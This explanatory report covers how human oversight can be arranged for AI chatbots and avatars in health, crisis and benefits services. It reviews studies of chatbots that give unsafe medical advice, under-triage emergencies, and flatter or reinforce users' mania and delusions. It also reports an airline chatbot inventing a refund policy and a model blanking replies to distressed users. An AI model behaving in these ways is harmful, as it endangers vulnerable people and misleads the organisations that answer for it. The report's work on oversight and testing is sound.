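# Keeping People Responsible for AI Chatbots and Avatars in Sensitive Services

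## Where a person can stand behind a chatbot or avatar

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in text or speech. An avatar is a computer-generated face, body or robot that delivers speech, whether a person or a program wrote the words. Hospitals, helplines, courts, ministries and advice services now use both to deal with the public. Many of these are sensitive services, meaning that a wrong or badly put message can harm someone's health or safety, or deprive them of liberty, money or legal rights. The deploying organisation is the body that offers the chatbot or avatar to the public, as distinct from the company that built the software.

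A common safeguard is a "human in the loop". In the broad sense, this means anyone who can affect the output or actions of an automated system. That includes both a pharmacist who reads every reply before the patient sees it and a manager who reads a sample of conversations a month later, but only the pharmacist can stop a dangerous reply from reaching the patient.

### AI that helps a person write, and AI that converses

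*AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) gave the field its standard definition. It defines AI-mediated communication as communication between people in which a computational agent works "on behalf of a communicator by modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to achieve some goal. Of the dimensions the paper uses to sort such systems, the two that matter most for oversight are magnitude, or how much the AI changes the message, and autonomy, or how far it can operate without the sender's supervision. The definition covers everything from a phone that corrects a nurse's spelling, which is low on both, to a chatbot that holds whole conversations with patients overnight, which is high on both.

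Hancock and colleagues' definition excludes assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which represent no other individual, but includes a bot that a political candidate uses to talk to many voters. A hospital's chatbot is closer to the candidate's bot, because patients will reasonably take its replies as the hospital's advice. The definition therefore needs only a small extension, to cover messages on behalf of an organisation as well as a person.

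It matters who appears to be speaking. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (Jang and Sundar, 2026) uses a typology by Sundar and Lee that separates an AI "Co-Author", which helps a person write a message that still appears to come from that person, from an AI "Converser", such as a chatbot, which is itself the communicator. One system can do both. A hospital might have a model draft replies for a pharmacist during the day and send them directly to patients at night, in the same chat window. An avatar makes the difference even harder to see, because the same face can deliver a script written last year, a sentence an operator just typed, or text that nobody has read.

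### Six positions

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, test any arrangement by asking what happens if the person does nothing. The person is a gate if nothing goes out, and at most a switch if the output goes out anyway, because a switch can stop or change the output but isn't needed for it to happen. For example, an approval screen that sends the draft after two minutes unless someone objects is a switch, even though it looks like a gate.

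The table sets out the positions a person can hold in a chatbot or avatar service.

| Position | What the person sees | When they can act | What they can no longer undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of a fixed script | Questions they expect, but no actual user | Before launch and at each revision | Wrong lines that users have already received |
| Prior approver | The user's message and the AI's draft | Before each reply goes out | A reply they have released, and the time the user spent waiting |
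| Live supervisor | The conversation as it happens | During the conversation | Words the user has already read or heard and acted on |
| Person on call for handover | Nothing, until the system or the user calls for them | From the handover onwards | Earlier replies, and conversations that never reach them |
| After-the-fact reviewer | Finished conversations, all or a sample | Once the conversation is over | Whatever the user did on the advice |
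| Named person responsible for the service | Reports, complaints and test results | Before launch and throughout operation, on the service as a whole | Any individual message |

A person can hold one of these positions without being an effective overseer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. A script author who never looks at the live service does not meet that definition, and neither does an approver who clicks "send" without reading. Baum and Laux make the same point about rubber-stamping.

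### One missed tablet

Suppose a patient is on day 12 of treatment for a blood clot in the leg. She takes one 15 mg tablet of rivaroxaban, a medicine that prevents clots, twice a day. At eight in the evening she writes to the hospital's chatbot that she forgot this morning's tablet and asks whether to take two now. The chatbot answers that she should never take two doses to make up for a missed one, and should take tonight's tablet as usual.

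That advice is wrong for this patient, though it is right for most medicines. The general rule in the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Advising on missed or delayed doses of medicines* is never to double a dose unless a prescriber advises it. But according to the MHRA's *Summary of Product Characteristics*, the prescribing document from the UK medicines regulator, a patient who misses a dose in the first 21 days should take it immediately to reach 30 mg that day, and may take two 15 mg tablets at once. From day 22 she will take one 20 mg tablet a day, and must not double the dose within a day to make up for a missed one. The correct answer to her question will therefore reverse in less than two weeks, and her message doesn't include enough information to tell which answer applies.

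**The writer of a fixed script** had to anticipate this problem months ago. If the writer copied the general rule into the script, every patient in the first three weeks gets the same wrong answer until somebody rewrites it. A better script would ask for the tablet strength and the date treatment began, or would refuse to answer dosing questions about this medicine. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service advises staff to check the leaflet supplied with the medicine or the NHS website first, and to use the general rule only if those don't cover the question. The writer's influence also depends on revisiting the script. Baum and Laux count setting rules in advance as a form of control only where people can inspect the running system and revise the rules.

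**A prior approver**, here a hospital pharmacist, sees the question and the draft before the patient sees anything. Only a person in this position can guarantee that the wrong sentence never reaches the patient. But the pharmacist needs to know that the patient is on day 12, so the screen should show the treatment record with the draft. Looking the question up may not help. The advice for patients on the NHS's *Rivaroxaban* page, reviewed in August 2026, is not to take two doses to make up for a missed one, with no exception for the first three weeks. A careful pharmacist who checked only that page would approve the error with more confidence.

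Some evidence suggests that approvers catch clear errors more readily than advice that is nearly right. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery, partly by editing AI drafts. One doctor corrected a draft that said surgeons put no needle in the eye. When editing directly, though, the doctors changed only 34 of the 144 drafts. One of them left in the advice to wash one's hair after a week, although he would have advised two, because the draft was "not completely wrong". The missed-tablet reply is dangerous because it also resembles ordinary good advice. Every approver is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Approval also causes delay. If the pharmacist reads the draft at eight the next morning, even a perfect correction comes too late for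 the previous day's dose.

**A live supervisor** sees the reply at about the same moment as the patient. If the supervisor spots a mistake while the patient is still in the conversation, the supervisor can take over, replacing the AI as the speaker, and correct it within a minute. If she has already read the wrong answer and closed the window, the supervisor needs her telephone number. Mistakes are even harder to correct when an avatar speaks aloud, because nobody can take back a spoken sentence.

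**The person on call for handover** may never hear of the patient. Handover means passing the user to a person or service outside the conversation, and it has to be triggered by a word in the message, low model confidence, or a request from the user. Nothing triggers it in this conversation, because the patient asked a clear question and got a clear answer. A rule that sends every dosing question about blood thinners to a pharmacist would have worked, because it depends on the subject of the question and doesn't require the software to detect its own mistake. The pharmacist would also need the transcript. Without it, the patient might be left with two conflicting answers and no explanation of the difference.

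**The after-the-fact reviewer** has the fullest view, with the whole conversation and the treatment record side by side, so the error is easy to see. But the reviewer also has the least power over that evening. By the time of the review, the chance to take 30 mg that day has passed, and under the prescribing document she should carry on with the usual doses the next day. The reviewer can telephone her, check how she is and correct the advice for next time. Later patients benefit more, if the review leads someone to change the system. If the reviewer checks only a sample of conversations, hers may not be included.

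If the same patient asked on day 30 and the chatbot told her to take two tablets, the reviewer would be in a worse position. The patient would have swallowed 40 mg instead of 20, and a later correction could not undo that. In that case, the NHS advises calling NHS 111, its urgent telephone line.

**The named person responsible for the service** probably never sees the message. This person decides beforehand whether the chatbot may answer dosing questions, whether the approver's screen shows the start date, and who is on duty at night. They can also suspend the service the morning after. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as deliberate, existing only where an organisation assigns people to it and trains them. It distinguishes real-time control of single outputs from the slower work of adjusting the system and enforcing the rules. The named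 person is responsible for making sure both happen.

An organisation can fill several of these positions at once, and for a service like this one it probably should. Giving them all to one person is less wise. The pharmacist who released the reply, for example, is a poor choice to judge later whether releasing it was reasonable. Baum and Laux warn that someone whose approval is part of the process has trouble keeping the distance needed to oversee it, and they suggest an independent overseer further from the front line.

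### Making a message better and answering for it

People who call for a human behind the chatbot often conflate two claims, that a person improves the messages and that a person must be accountable for them. Experiments can test the first claim, but the second depends on what an organisation owes the people it advises.

The newest evidence on whether combining people with AI improves results is mixed. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments in which people worked with generative AI. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.53). But in 171 comparisons from experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a third of a standard deviation (g = -0.35). So a pharmacist with an AI draft will probably do better than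 one without, but adding a pharmacist to a chatbot that is already more accurate than the pharmacist could make the answers worse. Results varied too widely between experiments to predict from the averages what will happen on a particular helpline. Combinations in which people and AI divided the work did better, although Vaccaro and colleagues treat that finding as exploratory.

The cataract study fits this pattern. Other doctors, who did not know how their colleagues had produced each answer, rated the edited drafts as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than answers written from scratch. But Sharma and colleagues did not include a condition in which raters saw every draft unedited, so their results are good evidence that drafts help doctors write better answers but much weaker evidence that doctors' editing improves the drafts.

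Human review sometimes reduces errors but still leaves too many. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system to accuse people of fraud. A later audit found that 93% of the fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a human had reviewed.

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons for putting a human in the loop. Besides correcting errors, they include giving reasons for a decision, respecting the dignity of the person it affects, and making sure someone is accountable. A regulator may want a human there for these other reasons even if accuracy does not improve.

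People's opinions about blame do not settle who should be responsible. Hancock and colleagues cite research in which readers held writers responsible for spelling errors despite the spell-checker. They also cite an experiment in which people blamed a conversation partner less for a failed task when AI had suggested the replies. If people blame the human sender less once an AI is involved, that is a reason to decide in advance who is accountable.

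Suppose the hospital tests its chatbot and finds that it gives correct dosing advice more often without the pharmacist's approval than with it. The hospital can then no longer justify the approval step as a way to improve the messages. The patient on day 12 still got the wrong answer, and she is owed an explanation, a correction and some assurance that the next patient will fare better. Software cannot owe her these things, but someone at the hospital does, and that person need not have read the message. The person who chose to let the chatbot answer dosing questions, and who can stop it, is a better candidate than a pharmacist who saw the draft for ten seconds.

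A need for accountability therefore does not by itself justify prior approval. Crootof and colleagues say a person might legitimately bear responsibility if they have the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. Without these, the person becomes what Elish and Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for outcomes they could not affect. A pharmacist who must release hundreds of replies a shift, on a screen that doesn't show start dates, fits that description. If a patient received the wrong dose, the hospital could name the pharmacist as responsible, but the pharmacist's approval would not have protected the patient.

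## What goes wrong when nobody is behind the conversation

A hospital whose pharmacist approves hundreds of drafts a shift might reasonably ask what would happen without the pharmacist. The answer depends on what the chatbot gets wrong by itself. Researchers have measured several kinds of failure, mostly with test questions and simulated users, and a 2023 case shows another kind in a live service. Newer models have greatly reduced some of these failures. Others come from how an organisation sets up and maintains its service, and a better model does little to prevent them.

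### Advice that is wrong for the person asking

The patient on rivaroxaban got a wrong answer because the chatbot never asked when her treatment began. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) found that failing to ask about the patient was also the most common fault in general medical advice. They typed 222 questions of the kind people ask search engines into the public websites of four chatbots. Physicians then rated the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They marked an answer as problematic if it fell below what a qualified doctor in the field would write, and as unsafe if acting on it could harm the patient.

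Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the fewest problematic answers (21.6%), followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash (27.5%), GPT-4o (31.5%) and Llama 3 (43.2%). Unsafe answers ranged from 5% for Claude to about 13% for GPT-4o and Llama. When asked about a constipated child, GPT-4o suggested water or diluted juice for a baby, although water can kill a young infant. A doctor would have asked how old the child was. For playdough stuck in a child's ear, GPT-4o suggested gently shaking the child's head. Poor writing was the least common complaint, so a parent would have had little reason to doubt these answers.

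The four chatbots mostly failed on different questions. All four gave acceptable answers to 80 questions, and all four gave problematic answers to only nine. An organisation that switches to a better model may therefore get fewer bad answers overall, but some will be to questions the old model handled well.

Only one physician rated each answer, and nobody measured how often doctors' own written answers are unsafe. Draelos and colleagues also collected nearly all the answers in late 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. The underlying problem is more likely to apply to them, because no model can adjust its answer to a child's age if nobody has supplied it. A hospital can instruct its chatbot to ask for the age, or connect it to the patient's record, and either step might help more than a newer model would.

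Chatbots can also misjudge how urgently a patient needs care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of OpenAI's consumer health service run between 9 and 11 January 2026, when the service used GPT-5 mini. Clinicians wrote 60 case descriptions, and the researchers presented each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and gender. The chatbot had to answer with one of four letters, each standing for a recommendation: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. In 52% of its answers to emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

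That figure comes from 33 of 64 answers about two conditions. The chatbot under-triaged the patient in 28 of 32 answers about an asthma attack, but in only 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. It did not under-triage in any of another 128 answers about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, which were all unmistakable from the description. The asthma patient could still speak in full sentences, and the chatbot repeatedly treated this as reassuring in its explanations, even when the description included measurements pointing to approaching respiratory failure. The chatbot also sent patients to a doctor unnecessarily, in 65% of the cases where they could safely have stayed at home.

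The format of the test also affected the result. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the basic version of each case to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original instructions, the models under-triaged the emergency in 8 of 48 answers (17%), all on one description of the asthma attack. When the models received the same emergencies as ordinary patient messages and answered in prose, the rate rose to 50%. But every answer counted as a miss in the prose test told the patient to get care the same day, which the scoring treated as "within 24 to 48 hours".

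So 52% is a poor estimate of how often a chatbot will fail a patient in an emergency. The evidence better supports the conclusion that models from early 2026 recognise textbook emergencies but are less reliable when an emergency is still developing. A hospital should test its chatbot on developing emergencies in its own chat window, with the chatbot answering in prose as it will for patients.

The hospital also cannot rely on a chatbot's confidence ratings to show when a person should take over. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), researchers asked each chatbot for a recommendation and a confidence rating. The chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and gave a high confidence rating every time, so a handover rule triggered by low confidence would have caught none of them.

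### Distress that the chatbot recognises but does not act on fully

A chatbot can identify a crisis correctly and still leave out the help the person needs. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Scale AI, measured how often this happens. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm. Each conversation has its own checklist, averaging about ten items, which covers matters such as recognising the crisis, calming the person and directing them to help. A clinician weighted each item, and a model's score for a conversation is the weight of the items it satisfied divided by the total weight.

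Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether a reply satisfied each item. On a sample of 75 conversations, the judges agreed with individual clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with one another (kappa of 0.73 versus 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement).

Rein and colleagues tested 25 models, including several from the second half of 2026. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest, at 88.4%, and the median model scored 71.4%. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 76.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.6%. The models rarely wrote anything harmful, and the median model satisfied 94.5% of the items on avoiding harmful replies. But it satisfied only 70.3% of the items on directing the person to help and 46.0% of those on calming the situation, so a test that checked only for harmful replies would have missed most of the problem.

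The most quoted result is that models failed to act in 35.3% of the conversations in which they had recognised the crisis. Models satisfied every item on recognition in 36,337 scored conversations, but in 12,824 of those they missed at least one item on directing the person to help, which counted as failing to act. Even the best model failed to act in 15.9% of the crises it recognised.

Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the failed conversations and found that 94.5% offered some route to a person, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. Most of these conversations gave incomplete or generic guidance, such as a telephone number without the particular safety step the clinician had asked for, so the failures do not mean that a third of suicidal users would get no help. In about a fifth of the longer exchanges in that sample, the model had mentioned a route to help earlier but left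 it out of the last reply, the only one scored.

Lack of knowledge explains little of this. When the researchers showed a model an item it had missed and two replies, it could usually pick the reply that met the item. Without seeing the item, it usually preferred its own reply. That suggests developers could improve the results through training or instructions, and Muse Spark 1.2 already does much better than most. But its median reply was 747 words long, compared with 320 for the typical model, and longer replies tended to score higher. Adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh. Someone in acute distress may not read 747 words, and an avatar would take about five minutes to say them and could easily misjudge the tone.

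Models scored 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on longer exchanges, nearly all of which had three messages from the user. Rein and colleagues could not establish why the score fell, since the longer conversations may have been harder or had more demanding checklists. They tried having clinicians rate each turn separately but stopped because the clinicians' ratings agreed barely more than they would by chance.

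On average, the models did not respond much better as the danger grew. They scored 70.5% when the user was only thinking about self-harm, 70.0% when the user was planning it and 71.9% when the user was acting on it. Chatbots also make errors in detecting a crisis, which is a separate task, so a service that relies on a chatbot for both detection and response will fail some people at each step.

### Conversations that gradually make things worse

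A chatbot can reinforce a user's illness through a series of replies, none of which looks dangerous on its own. For example, a user in a manic state might describe a grand business plan and say she hardly needs sleep. The chatbot praises her energy, helps with the plan, and then helps her work out how to spend her savings on it. Each of these replies might suit another customer.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues looked for this pattern in 810 conversations. They created 30 simulated users by pairing each of five psychological vulnerabilities, including psychosis, mania and depression, with each of six things a user might want, such as agreement with a belief or permission for a risky plan. An AI model played each user three times with each of nine chatbots, and each conversation lasted at most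 ten turns. Another model scored the chatbots' replies for concerning behaviour from 1 to 10.

Concern scores rose as the conversations went on, most steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis. Conversations with healthy simulated users who wanted the same things scored much lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average, close to the minimum of 1. GPT-5 averaged about 3, and Grok 4 did worst. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

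One experiment helps show whether a person could interrupt the process. Weilnhammer and colleagues found the first reply in a conversation that scored 7 or more, had an AI model rewrite it more safely, and let the conversation continue from there. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies were less concerning than in the original version, by about 0.4 points on average. The effect of changing one message was small, but it did not fade over those turns. A human supervisor who steps in early might do more, since a person can keep steering the conversation, but the experiment did not test this. It does suggest that supervisors need to see the earlier turns. Someone who reads each draft on its own could approve every message in the mania example without noticing a problem.

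The most visible progress on this failure has come from better models. Transluce, a research organisation that tests AI systems, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the relevant conversations, while the newest models did so in roughly 2% to 36%. Transluce also found almost no cases in which recent models endorsed or facilitated suicide.

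The remaining problems tended to occur when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Some recent models would still help with a farewell note, or write a story about suicide when details suggested that the user was writing about themselves. The range from 2% to 36% is so wide that managers can infer very little about their helpline's risk from the fact that it uses a recent model.

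The evidence on much longer conversations is still weak. To supplement DistressBench, Rein and colleagues had human testers try to make Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite misbehave in 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each. The testers succeeded in 18. This does not estimate ordinary risk, because the test covered one small model and the testers were trying to make it fail, but it shows that good behaviour over three messages does not guarantee the same over forty.

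### A chatbot that changes without its owner noticing

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, ran a helpline for more than twenty years. A handful of paid staff and up to 200 volunteers answered it, and nearly 70,000 people contacted it in 2022. In March 2023, soon after the staff voted to form a union, NEDA told them it would close the helpline at the start of June. It said that more and more callers were in crisis, which volunteers were not equipped to handle and which exposed the charity to legal liability. NEDA would continue to offer other resources, including Tessa, a chatbot available since early 2022.

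Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and Stanford built Tessa to lead people through a short course on body image, meant to prevent eating disorders. They did not design it to do a helpline's job. It followed rules and chose its replies from text that people had written in advance. In a randomised trial with about 700 women at risk of an eating disorder, those who used Tessa became less preoccupied with their weight and shape than those on a waiting list.

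Then Cass, the company that ran the software, enabled the system to generate its own answers. Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had herself had an eating disorder, tried Tessa at the end of May 2023, days before the helpline was due to close, and published its answers. It recommended losing one to two pounds a week, eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day and weighing herself regularly. A doctor might give many overweight patients the same advice, but it can make an eating disorder worse. NEDA first disputed Maxwell's account, then took Tessa offline after seeing the screenshots.

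The two organisations disagreed about how this had happened. Michiel Rauws, the chief executive of Cass, told NPR that the generative feature came with an upgrade in 2022 and that NEDA's contract covered it. Liz Thompson, who led NEDA, said nobody had told the charity about the change and that it would not have approved it. On either account, the trial had tested a different version of the product from the one people were using, and the charity learned this from a member of the public. It had already decided to close the helpline, where a person might have heard about the bad advice sooner.

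A current model would probably handle Maxwell's questions better, but eating disorders remain difficult for chatbots. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the company Mpathic found that chatbots still missed subtle signs of disordered eating, though they handled explicit talk of suicide better. The test included signs of disordered eating presented as dieting, discipline or fitness.

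Better models also don't prevent unnoticed changes, and may make them more common because suppliers replace their models so often. Meta switched the Llama version behind its public website while Draelos and colleagues were still collecting answers, so 15 of the 222 answers came from the old model and the rest from the new one. The researchers noticed because they were keeping records, but a patient would have seen the same web page before and after the switch.

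An upgrade can raise the overall score while making the answers worse. Rein and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 returned a blank in 7.5% of the DistressBench conversations, apparently because a filter blocked the reply. They could not tell whether the filter was run by the model's supplier or by the service they used to reach it. The model returned blanks in 34.2% of conversations in which the user was becoming agitated, but in only 0.8% of those in which the user was planning suicide. With Fable 5.1, the filtering eased and the overall score rose from 69.4% to 71.6%. But in the 668 conversations that both versions answered, the score fell from 74.9% to 72.6%.

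An organisation that compared only the overall scores would have recorded an improvement. When the supplier changes the system, the named person responsible for the service has to make sure that someone finds out, reruns the old tests and reads some of the answers. The named person must also have the authority to refuse the upgrade.

### Things a chatbot cannot do from inside the conversation

Even a chatbot that always gave the right advice would depend on the user to carry it out. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that in 60% of the prose answers to the four emergency descriptions, the urgency depended on something the patient had to check or report. This is sensible, and a nurse on a telephone line does the same, but it means patients have to assess themselves. Someone struggling for breath has to judge how bad it is, and someone who is confused may not know it. A clinician in the room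 can see the colour of a breathless patient's lips. Better models can generate better questions, and may soon interpret a video or a reading from a home device, but somebody still has to be with a patient who cannot answer.

People may also confide in a chatbot about a danger that they hide from everyone else. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) reported the death of Sophie Rottenberg, aged 29, who had confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. A friend who had read those messages could have telephoned her parents or gone to her home. However, one death cannot show that a person in the chatbot's place would have saved her, because she might not have confided in a person.

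Engineers can give software some of these abilities, for example by connecting a chatbot to an alarm or letting it call the emergency services. But an alarm at night is only useful if the organisation has someone on duty who knows where the user is and is allowed to act.

Making exceptions raises a different difficulty, because it requires authority. Suppose a man misses the deadline for a housing benefit because he was in hospital. A ministry's chatbot can explain the deadline, but he needs an official who can extend it. Worse, the chatbot may describe an exception that does not exist. Air Canada's chatbot did this with a refund for a bereaved passenger, and a tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. The ministry could let software grant extensions in cases it has foreseen, such as a documented hospital stay. In cases it has not foreseen, someone must have the authority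 to make an exception, and improving the model does not give it that authority.

### How far to trust tests with simulated users

Most of the evidence on distress and on gradually worsening conversations comes from simulated users. Researchers could not ethically assign suicidal people to a chatbot that might encourage suicide. With simulation, they can also test every model with the same user, which makes comparisons fair, and organisations can learn which kinds of conversation to worry about before a real person has one.

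Testing with simulated users cannot show how often real users come to harm. Weilnhammer and colleagues told the model playing the user to try to provoke a failure, and to end the conversation once it had succeeded. Transluce designed many of its 157 simulated users as difficult cases. The resulting failure rates are for chatbots under pressure. A real service might have fewer failures because most of its users are not trying to cause any. It might also have failures that no simulation includes, from users who write in another language, mention the important fact last or stop replying. The simulated users in DistressBench follow a fixed script, so their next message is the same whether the chatbot's last reply was comforting or frightening.

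Human raters in the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues judged 80% of the simulated exchanges to be broadly plausible or genuine. This is evidence that the messages read realistically, but only real use can show whether a person would have believed the chatbot, followed its advice or called the number it gave them.

Many tests also reach the model through the developer interface (API) instead of the app that people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit of ChatGPT, reported large differences between the API and the app. Transluce found that, apart from banners pointing to sources of help, consumer apps were not generally safer. Both can be true because an app can behave differently without behaving better. A helpline that adds its own instructions, filters and avatar has built yet another product, so published scores for the underlying model are at best a starting point.

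People can also get poor results from a chatbot that does well when tested alone. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* discusses the ChatGPT Health study alongside a randomised experiment in which Bean, Payne and colleagues gave members of the British public medical scenarios to work through. When the models were given the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group without them. Some participants left out important details when they described the case, and others received a correct suggestion but did not act on it. A hospital that tested only the model would have missed these failures. The experiment used older models, such as GPT-4o, and the participants were only pretending to be ill.

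## Deciding which conversations need a person

Most messages to a public service can do little harm. A council chatbot that gives the wrong closing time wastes somebody's bus fare, but a tenant can lose her home if it misreads a date on a letter. If staff check both answers with equal care, they will have less time for the letter. A service therefore needs to tell such conversations apart before it launches and record its reasons so that someone can challenge them later.

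### Sorting by conversation

Managers can't reliably decide which conversations need a person by channel or by user. A tenant may ask about opening hours and an eviction notice within five minutes, in the same chat window, so assigning staff to the telephone and the chatbot to the website would leave the chatbot to handle both questions. Reserving staff for people whose files say "vulnerable" would probably miss her too, because her file is unlikely to say so on the day the notice arrives.

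Sorting by kind of conversation works better. A kind is a group of exchanges in which people want the same thing settled and would act on the answer in much the same way. To find the kinds, staff can take a few hundred recent contacts from telephone notes, emails and the front desk. For each contact, they write down what the person wanted, what the person would have done with the answer, and how the answer might have been wrong. They then group similar contacts and apply the five questions below to each group. If two contacts in one group get different results, the group is too broad. For example, "benefit refusals" will include people who want a refusal letter explained and people whose claims nobody has decided yet.

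People change the subject, so the software has to sort the conversation again at every message. It should move a conversation to stricter treatment as soon as one message calls for it, and should not move it back just because the next message is harmless. For example, a woman who has just mentioned a violent partner may then ask when the office opens. If the software cannot tell which of two kinds a message belongs to, it should apply the stricter treatment.

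### Five questions to ask of each kind

One consideration in deciding whether a conversation needs a person is how bad the worst likely error would be. An error is likely if tests, complaints or staff experience show that it can happen in ordinary use. The worst imaginable error is not a useful guide, because any conversation could conceivably end in disaster. Staff should describe the error as a loss to the user, such as a month's rent or a missed court date, because "inaccurate answer" doesn't distinguish a serious error from a minor one.

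Reviewing a conversation afterwards helps only if the organisation can still undo the harm. If reviewers read a conversation within *r* days, need *c* days to reach the user and *f* days to put things right, then *r* + *c* + *f* must be less than *T*, the number of days from the conversation until the loss becomes final. For example, a tenant has 14 days to respond to an eviction notice and first shows it to the chatbot on day four, when ten days remain. A weekly review could take up to seven days, reaching her three more and preparing a response another two. Those 12 days would fit within the full 14, but not within the ten she has left. For a missed tablet, *T* may be a few hours.

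Whether a conversation needs a person depends partly on whether the user could notice an error. Someone given the wrong opening hours finds out when the office is locked, but someone wrongly told that she has no claim to a benefit does not apply, receives no decision letter and may never find out. She won't complain either, so a low number of complaints is poor evidence that the chatbot handles such questions well.

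A chatbot's answer commits the organisation if the user could reasonably hold the organisation to it, as with a refund, a payment plan or a refusal. Air Canada's chatbot committed the airline without anyone intending it, so a disclaimer may not protect an organisation. The organisation has to authorise such commitments or prevent the chatbot from making them.

An organisation may owe the user a person's judgement because the law requires it, or because the outcome depends on discretion or on whether to believe someone's account. Whether it does is the easiest question to answer too generously, because many people would like to deal with a person. A useful test is whether the person could change the outcome after hearing from this particular user. For example, if a benefit starts at 66 and the applicant is 61, an official can be kind but can't change the outcome.

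When a checker has to act depends on how serious an error would be, whether it can be reversed, and how likely the user is to notice it. If the error is small, or the user will notice it in time, a fixed script or an unsupervised chatbot is enough, with someone reading a sample of conversations afterwards. If the error is serious but can still be reversed after a review, reviewers should read every conversation of that kind, because a sample would miss most of the people affected. If the error is serious, unlikely to be noticed and soon irreversible, a person has to act before the user relies on the answer. That means approving the answer before it is sent if the user can safely wait, and supervising the conversation live or taking it over immediately if waiting would cause harm.

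The questions about commitment and judgement concern authority, so making the system more accurate does not change how they are answered. If a system's reply commits the organisation, someone with the power to make that commitment has to authorise it, either case by case or through a rule approved in advance. If the organisation owes the user a judgement, an official has to hear the user's side and decide.

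Organisations should not add the answers up into a risk score, because four reassuring answers could then outweigh one alarming answer. A score also wrongly implies that the positions can be ranked from weak to strong. For someone in danger tonight, an approver who starts work at nine tomorrow is worse than a person on call.

### Six conversations at a housing and benefits service

Suppose a city's housing and benefits service has a chatbot that answers at all hours and staff who work nine to five on weekdays. Suppose also that tenants have 14 days to respond to an eviction notice, claimants have a month to appeal against a refusal, and the service can backdate a late claim by one month.

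| Conversation | Worst likely error | Can the service undo it? | Would the user notice? | Does it commit the service? | Does the service owe a person's judgement? | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | A wasted journey | Yes, the next day | Yes, at the door | No | No | Author of a fixed script; someone reviews a sample |
| Eligibility estimate | An eligible person never applies | Fully, for one month | Not if the estimate is "no" | Possibly, if it sounds final | Not yet | Reviewer reads every "no" within a week |
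| Eviction notice | The tenant misses the deadline and loses her home | For 14 days at most | No | Rarely | Often, because the facts are in dispute | Housing adviser approves each reply; immediate handover if time is short |
| Benefit refusal | A family wrongly goes without income | Partly, on appeal | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Official decides before the letter goes out |
| Appeal | The service fails to record it in time | For one month | Not until too late | Yes | Yes | A different official hears and decides it |
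| Disclosure of abuse | The abuser finds out | No | Too late | It may trigger legal duties | Yes | Trained person on call at all hours |

Even a wrong answer about opening hours can make a claimant miss the last day to deliver an appeal form and lose her chance to appeal. The service can deal with this without paying anyone to monitor these questions, by adding to the script that people may submit forms online until midnight.

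The two possible errors in the eligibility estimate have different consequences. If the chatbot wrongly tells someone that she probably qualifies, she applies and an official corrects the mistake. If it wrongly tells her that she doesn't, she doesn't apply, so no official can correct it. The service should therefore treat "yes" and "no" as different kinds of conversation. It can let the chatbot give encouraging estimates without review, while a reviewer reads every discouraging one within a week and, before the month runs out, contacts anyone who was misled. It could also have the chatbot invite everyone to apply whatever the estimate, though officials would then have more hopeless claims to process.

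With an eviction notice, prior approval makes sense because the tenant usually has time. If an adviser takes one working day to check the chatbot's reading of the notice, the tenant loses one of her 14 days. The chatbot should first ask for the date on the notice. If only a day or two remains, or the landlord is already changing the locks, the conversation should go straight to a person, because waiting for approval could do more harm than a chatbot error.

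A refusal is the service's own act, so an official should make the decision and sign it. The chatbot can still explain the refusal letter afterwards, provided it uses only the reasons on file. A claimant who is given the wrong reason may gather evidence that doesn't help her appeal. At first, a reviewer should check every explanation within a few days, while the claimant still has most of the month allowed for an appeal.

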